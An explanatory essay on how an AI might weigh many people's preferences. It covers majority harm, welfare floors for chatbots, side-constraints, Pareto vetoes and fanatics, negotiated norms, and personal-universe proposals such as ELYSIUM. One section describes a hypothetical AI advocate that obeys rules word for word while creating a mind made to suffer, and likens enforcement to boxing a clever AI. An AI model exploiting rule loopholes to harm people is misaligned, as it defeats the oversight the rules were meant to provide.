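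The gains are large, but there are some reasons for caution. The experiments date from 2024, there was one run per setting, and GPT-4o acted as rater, teacher and final judge in the main runs. More importantly for Ana and Ben, the rater was a single AI. It gave each answer one rating, and such ratings can't form a cycle as the ten people's majorities did. The experiments therefore showed that the training procedure works, but didn't test it on the majority preferences of a group of people. Tsai and colleagues also say that the theory's guarantees don't carry over to the practical version.

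### When 51% would mildly prefer harm

Suppose a policy would make 51 of 100 people gain 1 point each and the other 49 lose 100 points each. The policy changes the total by 51 − 4,900 = −4,849, so an AI that maximises the total would reject it. An AI that uses the product or the minimum would also reject it, if the fallback is to leave everyone alone and each person's zero is set at that fallback. But the policy wins a majority vote by 51 to 49. This makes it the Condorcet winner, so an AI that uses the maximal lottery would adopt it with certainty.

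Like some voting methods, RLHF doesn't account for how strong people's preferences are, so 80 people with a slight preference can outvote 20 with a strong one.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* proposes giving each group influence in proportion to its share of the population. Strict proportionality would be better for the 49 than majority rule, but an AI that chose at random in proportion to support would still harm them 51% of the time. To protect them, the AI would have to account for how much they would lose, or follow a rule that forbids the harm altogether.

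When the choice is only about what a chatbot says, the AI can offer several answers and let each user pick. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) proves that drawing repeated answers from a Nash-trained model isn't enough. If 51% of users prefer one answer, a user who asks such a model for ten answers can get ten copies of that one. The paper's method instead trains the model to produce a good set of answers, which gives people in the minority a better chance of finding one they like.

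Most of the other rules still pick one outcome for everybody. Ben gives way if they go to the concert and Ana gives way if they go on the walk, so changing the formula only changes who gives way. A lottery lets them share the risk of giving way, but they still spend the evening in the same place. Offering a choice of answers avoids this problem for chatbot users, but the 49 people can't choose what the other 51 do to them.

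## Limits on the total, agreed norms and separate worlds

An AI could protect the 49 people by never imposing a loss of 100 on anyone, whatever the other 51 would gain. It could still add up scores for every choice within that limit. For example, the AI choosing Ana and Ben's evening might be barred from leaving either of them with a score below 3.

| | Ana | Ben | Sum | Sum with Ben's scores doubled | Meets a floor of 3 |
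|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concert | 10 | 1 | 11 | 12 | No |
| Film | 7 | 3 | 10 | 13 | Yes |
| Walk | 4 | 4 | 8 | 12 | Yes |

The floor rules out the concert, and the film has the higher total of the two remaining evenings. Protecting Ben lowers the total by one point.

Doubling the weight of Ben's scores leads to the same choice, but no fixed weight can replace the floor for every set of options. If another evening gave Ana 30 and Ben 2, its total with Ben's score doubled would be 34, against 13 for the film, and Ben would fall below 3. A bigger weight only raises the score Ana needs for this to happen. If Ben's scores count $k$ times, an evening that gives him 2 beats the film once Ana gets more than $7 + k$. Extra weight also changes choices where every option already keeps Ben above the floor. Between (10, 4) and (7, 6), an AI with a floor of 3 picks the first, which has the higher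 sum, while an AI that doubles Ben's scores picks the second.

The right weight therefore depends on the options, as it did when Ana, Ben and Chloe divided an evening between music, silence and talk. In that example, Ben's scores got an extra weight of 0.375. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this extra weight is also the rate at which the total falls as Ben's floor rises, so raising his floor from 4 to 4.1 would lower the total by 0.0375. As a floor rises, each further equal increase lowers the total by at least as much as the one before.

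A floor can also be impossible to meet. None of the three evenings gives Ben more than 4, so an AI with a floor of 5 could not choose any of them. It needs a second rule for such cases, for example lowering the floor to the highest level that some option gives everyone.

### Floors for a chatbot

Chatbot developers choose among settings of a model's parameters, but it is hard to see how changing a parameter affects each person. The main theorem in Wojtowicz and colleagues avoids this problem by describing a model in terms of its effects.

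Suppose a chatbot chooses between two answers to every question. For half of the questions, one answer is a unit warmer than the other, and for the other half, one answer is a unit shorter. The chatbot's *impact* is how much more warmth and brevity it provides, on average, than it would by tossing a coin. If it always gives the warmer or shorter answer, its impact is 0.25 on both warmth and brevity. Ana gains 12 points per unit of warmth and loses 4 per unit of brevity, while Ben loses 8 per unit of warmth and gains 6 per unit of brevity.

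| | Warmth | Brevity | Ana | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Highest total with a floor of 0 | 0.1875 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |

Without a floor, Ben does worse than he would if the chatbot picked answers at random. To raise him to a floor of zero, the chatbot gives the warmer answer seven times out of eight instead of every time.

The theorem covers any number of features and people, as long as each person's welfare is a weighted sum of the features. In that case, any mix of two achievable impacts is also achievable, and exactly one setting of the relevant parameters produces each impact. The exceptions are the extreme impacts, which a model can approach but not reach. Developers can therefore choose the impacts they want and then work out which model produces them. Each floor rules out some of the possible impacts, and finding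 the best remaining one is a routine calculation.

Developers can, for example, set the floor at zero, so that nobody does worse than they would under random answers, or let each person lose at most a fixed share of the most they could have gained. Neither floor requires the AI to decide whether Ana is better off than Ben, because each person's floor is set on their own scale. Adding up the scores still requires a common unit.

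A third version, *public spirit*, lets people lose something if others gain enough. For a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, it allows a change only if, for each person who loses,

$$(1 - \gamma) \times \text{their loss} \le \gamma \times \text{the rise in average welfare}.$$

Replacing the film with the concert takes 2 points from Ben and raises the average by 0.5, so the AI may do it only if $\gamma$ is at least 0.8. At $\gamma = 0$, the AI may not make anyone lose points.

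Floors give people a reason to misreport what they want. If Ben claimed to gain only 4 points per unit of brevity, the AI would calculate that he needed more protection from warmth and would cut warmth to 0.125. His real welfare would then be 0.5 instead of 0. Floors also give developers a reason to leave some people out of the data. In the data on chatbot answers, removing a person whose floor was hard to meet made everyone else better off, and a floor can't protect somebody who isn't in the data.

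The AI could answer each question as a randomly chosen person would, a method called *random dictatorship*. Nobody could then gain by lying, because a person's report matters only when the AI follows it. Using people's real choices in four areas, Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated how much of the highest possible total satisfaction this method would lose.

| What people chose between | Share of the highest total lost | Average majority margin |
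|---|---|---|
| Patients who need a kidney | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Chatbot answers | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Recipients of donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Victims in trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The loss was smaller where people agreed more. In theory the AI could lose nearly all of the total satisfaction, because a few people may care enormously about something that most others mildly oppose. A random dictatorship can't replace a floor, since with chatbot answers it still left some people worse off than random answers would. Floors were tested only on the chatbot answers, so it is unclear how much they would reduce the total in the other three areas.

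The assumption about weighted sums held up fairly well. When the researchers allowed each feature's value to follow a curve instead of a straight line, predictions clearly improved only for the kidney choices. Treating people's utilities as straight lines when they were curved would have reduced welfare by about 1% for those choices, and by at most 4% in the other areas.

### What an AI may do to people

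A floor limits how badly off people can end up, while the side-constraints that Nozick defended in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* limit what an agent may do to them. If Ben falls ill and drops below 3, a floor requires the AI to help him, perhaps by making Ana worse off, but a side-constraint against harming him does not. If Ben's score is 8, the floor allows the AI to read his diary in secret, but a side-constraint could forbid it however well he is doing.

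Side-constraints also differ from the goal of minimising rights violations. Suppose a mob will kill five innocent people unless the AI hands over a sixth for it to kill. An AI that minimises violations hands that person over, because one killing is fewer than five. An AI with a side-constraint against taking part in killing refuses, although more people die. Nozick called minimising violations a "utilitarianism of rights". It changes what the system counts, but it still lets the system sacrifice one person to improve a total.

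Nozick argues that someone who cares about rights can still accept more violations of them, because the sixth person has a separate life and isn't a resource for saving others. This explains why the AI wrongs the sixth person by handing them over, but it becomes less convincing as the number of victims grows. Nozick left open whether an agent may break a constraint to prevent a catastrophe.

Side-constraints would be hard to apply to an AI that runs a large part of people's lives, because they depend on the difference between doing harm and allowing it. If the AI manages a hospital's timetable and cancels an operation, it may be unclear whether it has harmed the patient or only failed to help. The AI also needs a rule about risk, since almost everything it does could kill someone. A rule that allowed any action with less than a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone would allow up to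 about 1,000 deaths over a billion actions.

### Acting only when nobody loses

The strictest floor guarantees each person at least what they already have, so the AI may make only Pareto improvements. The researcher known as davidad suggested adding this floor to the parliament that a single fanatic could exploit. The delegates would then negotiate only over plans that leave nobody worse off than in a world without a superintelligent AI. The fanatic couldn't ask for heretics to be hurt, because that would leave the heretics worse off.

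Cederborg replied that, among billions of people, no such plan would exist. Suppose Bob thinks that any AI with enough power to punish heretics has a duty to do so. He would rather have no such AI than let one that neglects this duty decide the world's future. Bob considers Dave a heretic, and Dave doesn't want to suffer.

| What the AI does | Bob, compared with no AI | Dave, compared with no AI |
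|---|---|---|
| Punishes Dave | Better off | Worse off |
| Leaves Dave alone and helps everybody | Worse off | Better off |
| Nothing at all | Worse off | No change |

In every row, one of them is worse off. If one person in a billion shared Bob's view, a population of eight billion would contain eight such people on average, with about a 0.03% chance of containing none.

A reader objected that even fanatics can usually be compensated for what heretics get. Suppose an AI can produce 20 cakes for nine heretics and one fanatic, who loses a point for every cake a heretic gets. The AI could give each heretic one cake and the fanatic eleven. Each heretic gains 1 point and the fanatic gains 11 − 9 = 2, so everyone is better off. Fanatics and heretics already trade with each other, which suggests that most fanatics would accept such a deal.

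Cederborg answered that no number of cakes would compensate Bob, because he judges an AI by this one failure. The reader then suggested comparing each plan with a world in which the AI exists but does nothing. The AI Bob objects to would already exist in that world, so its existence would no longer count against a plan. But someone else might think that an AI that never acts isn't in charge of anything, and that it becomes an unethical ruler only when it acts without punishing heretics. That person would veto every plan that left heretics unpunished, and Dave would veto every plan that punished them, so no plan would remain.

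In Cederborg's most extreme case, everyone is already burning. Two men, Gregg and Jeff, each want all heretics to suffer, and each possible person is a heretic to at least one of them. Putting out anyone's fire would make one of the two men worse off, so it wouldn't be a Pareto improvement.

Cederborg seems right about the rule as written, because it gives a veto to anyone who disapproves strongly enough. Economists who call a policy a Pareto improvement don't ask whether it upsets people who want others to burn in hell. An AI could likewise disregard any wish for someone else to do badly when it tests a plan, but its designers would again have to decide which preferences to drop.

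Even then, most useful plans have losers. A cure for a disease puts sellers of the old treatment out of work. The AI might compensate them, since a plan that gives some people 100 points and takes 10 from others leaves plenty to share. But it would need to identify every loser and know how much each had lost. Missing one would break its own rule, and it would rarely act if it stopped whenever it was unsure.

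An AI that finds no acceptable plan and does nothing at least harms nobody directly. But people would go on dying of diseases it could have cured, and its makers or their competitors would probably build another AI without the rule.

### Norms instead of a shared total

An AI constrained by floors and vetoes still judges options by everyone's preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues against having AI systems maximise a shared objective. It proposes that each system instead follow norms suited to its job and negotiated by the people it affects. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road. An assistant would serve its user but refuse to help with harming other people.

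Ana, Ben and Chloe might agree to take turns choosing what happens in their one room. The AI would then need to know whose turn it is, not how much anyone cares. If Ana scores music at 13, taking turns for three evenings gives a total of 17 + 14 + 14 = 45, compared with 51 for three evenings of music. Ben gets 14 instead of 6, and Ana gets 17 instead of 39. Ana might still accept the norm because she expects to be outnumbered on other occasions, or because she thinks it fair.

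Preferences would still matter as evidence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that RLHF annotators often judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they would personally enjoy it. Their judgments therefore help a model learn a standard, but weighting them all equally isn't always the best way to find it. If most annotators don't notice a certain kind of insult, a model trained on the majority's judgments will learn to treat it as harmless. Developers could instead ask the people such insults target, who probably know more about their effects. Likewise, even if most users enjoyed a chatbot that copies published stories, the norm could let copyright holders refuse.

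To find the norms, developers would first need to identify the people the system affects. Those people, or bodies that represent them, would then negotiate general requirements rather than every detail of the training. Some existing methods do part of this for chatbots by asking members of the public for principles and training a model to follow them. Since no agreement covers every situation, the AI would have to fill the gaps through what psychologists call *virtual bargaining*, which means working out what the parties would have agreed to if they had discussed the case.

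An agreement also has to be fair, and there are two main accounts of what makes it fair. On the first, everyone must gain compared with a starting position that was itself fair. On the second, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's *contractualism*, principles are right if nobody could reasonably reject them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues lean towards the second kind but don't try to settle the question.

They give practical as well as moral reasons for preferring norms. An AI that optimised the preferences of all humanity would have to solve an enormous planning problem, and no company or government has an incentive to build a machine that serves everyone impartially. If somebody did build one, it would concentrate immense power, and the result might reflect its creators' values more than anyone else's. Norms require less of everybody, since two people who value time and safety very differently can still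 agree on a speed limit.

If the parties can't agree on norms, the consequences depend on how much a system affects outsiders. If it affects them very little, each side can run its own AI and lose only the benefits of cooperating. If it affects them a lot, the disagreement could lead to destructive conflict or let some operators profit at others' expense. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that the parties would at least negotiate minimum safety standards to avoid the worst outcomes. They also argue that adding up preferences carries an even greater risk of conflict, because a single scale for comparing everyone's preferences is harder to agree on than norms.

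That last argument is persuasive for familiar jobs like driving but weaker for virtual bargaining. To work out what people would have agreed to, an AI has to predict what each of them wants, what they would do without a deal, and how they would split the gains. It therefore needs a bargaining rule such as Nash's, so someone still has to choose a formula. Fanatics are a problem for bargaining too, since Bob will never agree to an AI that leaves heretics alone. Scanlon's test lets us set his refusal aside as unreasonable, but somebody has to judge what is reasonable, and those judgments have often gone against unpopular minorities.

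### Boundaries and personal universes

People who can't agree on norms could live apart. Separate rooms gave Ana, Ben and Chloe what they wanted without anyone having to weigh their preferences, and several writers have tried to extend that solution to everybody.

Critch (2022) argues in *«Boundaries», Part 1* that game theory and bargaining theory lack the concept of a boundary, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence or a national border. Boundaries could determine what people get if they fail to agree. Ana's threat to drum under Ben's window got her the concert because it made his fallback worse. If the AI assumed that without a deal each person would stay on their own side of the boundary, both fallbacks would be a quiet evening at home, and the product rule would choose the film.

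Critch treats boundaries as more basic than preferences. On that view, Ben's skin protects him even if other people would pay a great deal to cross it, and an AI doesn't have to work out how much he minds. But light, cooking smells and surgeons' knives all cross boundaries, so somebody has to decide which crossings need permission. Boundaries also don't settle what to do with things outside all of them, such as the colour of the sky.

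In *Personal Universes*, Yampolskiy (2019) proposes giving each person their own simulated world. He divides the alignment problem into learning each person's values, combining them and building a machine that acts on the result. It seems impossible to him to combine values without sacrificing somebody's interests, so he would skip that step. A superintelligent AI would run one universe per person and keep adjusting it to that person's values. Someone could be a king, face dangers that match their skill, or undo an action they regretted. People could share a universe if they accepted a common set of values, with a "divorce" option if the arrangement stopped working.

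Yampolskiy claims that this is better for everyone except people who want others' worlds to suit their occupants less. That exception is large and includes the fanatics who caused the trouble. He acknowledges that people with extreme preferences might try to sabotage other universes or the physical world that runs them. He also leaves open how the AI should divide resources and how living in a "fake" world would affect people.

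The proposal also makes real friendship difficult. The other inhabitants of a personal universe would be characters without consciousness, and he suggests that people should probably forget they are in a simulation. Ben would then feel satisfied but have no true friend, as with the actor who never drops the pretence. If the characters were conscious, Ben could have a real friend, but somebody would have to protect that friend from Ben.

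### Dividing resources between worlds

*The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024) describes a similar future with more rules. Every person has an *advocate*, an AI that works out what they would want on reflection and builds a personal utopia for them. People may pool their resources and live together. A few baseline rules apply everywhere, including "no unwanted torture, even if the torturer enjoys it" and a ban on using a utopia as a weapon.

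Somebody still has to decide how much each person gets. Equal shares are the obvious choice and don't require comparing people's utilities, but they won't give the highest total. Suppose Ana's satisfaction is the square root of her share and Ben's is twice the square root of his. An AI dividing 10 units to maximise total satisfaction gives Ana 2 and Ben 8, for a total of 7.07. Equal shares give 6.71, about 5% less. Most people would probably accept that loss to avoid having an AI decide who makes better use of resources.

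It is harder to stop people from caring about one another's worlds. Roko thinks such concern matters much less than wanting a good place of one's own, and notes that people who live far apart rarely need the police, because most conflict comes from living close together. But distance works partly because people far away are hard to observe and reach, and a powerful advocate could observe and reach them. Roko also expects people to start haggling over what rights they have in other people's utopias.

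Roko suggested settling such disputes through a kind of simulated war. Anyone could block a computation in somebody else's world by giving up as many resources as it uses, and both sides' resources would be destroyed. Since both sides would lose, they would have a strong reason to negotiate.

Cederborg pointed out that people who need little give up little by harming others. Suppose everyone has 100 units, and ten people need only 10 each to live as they like. Together they have 900 units to spare, enough to wipe out the entire worlds of nine people they hate. They could also threaten their victims, and the threats would be credible because the ten could carry them out without giving up anything they care about.

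A majority could do the same on a larger scale. If 55 out of 100 people gave up 4,500 of their combined 5,500 units, they could destroy everything the other 45 owned. The majority would still have about 18 units each, and could use some of them to hurt the minority further.

Roko replied that the system should ban threats, as countries ban protection rackets, and that a majority this hostile would stop anyone from building ELYSIUM with a rule against what the majority planned to do. Cederborg answered that banning threats doesn't help when people would gladly carry them out. He also thought Roko was confusing today's uncoordinated public with the advocates who would later represent the same people, since people today might not block a rule just because their advocates would one day want to break it. Cederborg has the better argument here, because the simulated war protects people who value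 their resources highly from one another but leaves everyone exposed to those who have more than they need and want to do harm.

### Minds made to suffer

A personal utopia may contain new minds, and its owner has great power over them. Under ELYSIUM's rules, a created mind must enthusiastically consent to its creation, and nobody may torture it. Cederborg described how a hostile advocate could follow both rules and still make someone suffer.

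In his example, Bob doesn't want to hurt anyone, but it is important to him that an ethical AI built his utopia, and he thinks an ethical AI must punish heretics like Steve. Bob's advocate therefore designs OldSteve, the person Steve would have become under certain circumstances. OldSteve believes he has a duty to exist, so he consents enthusiastically. He then suffers terribly because of how his own mind works, without anyone torturing him. Steve thinks of OldSteve as a version of himself and would be horrified. The advocate could make many copies of OldSteve and keep them alive for a very long time.

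The consent rule fails here because the advocate chooses which mind to ask. Among all the minds it could create, it can find one that will agree to almost anything, so agreement is weak evidence that the life is good.

Roko suggested giving created minds a right to leave, borrowing from the writer Scott Alexander, who imagined an archipelago of very different communities. Its central government teaches every child about the other islands and how to move to one. This teaching would help a mind that stays because it has been misled, but Cederborg replied that OldSteve isn't short of information. Minds that left without resources might have nowhere to go, but if they took a share with them, people could gain resources for their side by creating minds that would leave and support it.

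Banning new minds altogether would be simpler, but it has drawbacks. Roko imagines a man who fills his world with companions designed to adore him. Their lives may not be the best possible for them, but the companions might enjoy those lives and object to a rule that would have prevented them. Such cases might be common, because many people would want a world where they rank above everyone else. Roko sees no clear line between acceptable and unacceptable cases, and suggests relying on informed consent and a test of how much of a mind's existence is miserable.

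That test might well catch OldSteve, who is miserable most of the time. Cederborg accepts that designers could close this gap, but he worries that a clever enough advocate would find others that no human had thought of.

### Can rules hold back a hostile advocate?

Roko first replied that this is a problem only if the advocates are far more powerful than the AIs that check for aggression. Cederborg answered that his example already assumes perfect enforcement. Bob's advocate doesn't break any rule, so a stronger enforcer would have nothing to punish. He compared this to keeping a clever AI in a box that humans designed, and said that if it matters that the AI stays inside, it is safer not to build one that wants to get out.

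Roko then proposed letting AIs help negotiate the rules at the start, so that the rules wouldn't depend on human foresight alone. But a negotiation needs a fallback in case the parties can't agree, and the random draw in the parliament had already shown that a fallback can look reasonable and still give power to people who want to hurt others.

Roko also suggested a "cosmic block", which would let Steve prevent other utopias from knowing about him, apart from a few fixed checks such as whether torture is happening in his. Bob's advocate wouldn't know that Steve existed, so it couldn't target him. For this to work, Bob would also have to forget Steve and every conversation about him. If Steve had been a close friend or an enemy, that would remove a large part of Bob's past, and the advocate would have to infer Bob's wishes from what was left. The advocate might still discover Steve through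 his effects on people and groups that still remembered their own history.

Cederborg's argument works best against rules that an AI applies word for word. A human judge who saw what Bob's advocate was doing would still call it torture, and an enforcing AI might do the same if it understood the purpose of the rules. Cederborg allows that the balance of power would matter if some AI were trying to prevent everything bad, but notes that the proposal neither includes such an AI nor says how to define what it should prevent. An enforcer with that much discretion would need its own account of what harms people, and everyone would have to live under that account, including those who had moved to separate worlds because they disagreed about what counts as harm.

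Cederborg would rather change what the advocates want, by giving Steve a say over any preferences about him that an AI adopts. He argued that this wouldn't create contradictions, because Steve would control only which preferences about him an AI adopts, not everything that happens to him or that he cares about. Roko answered that sharing influence over one AI's preferences would cause far more conflict than giving people separate places. Cederborg's rule might stop Bob's advocate from creating OldSteve, if wanting to punish heretics by tormenting their alternative selves counts as a preference about Steve. It wouldn't protect newly created strangers.
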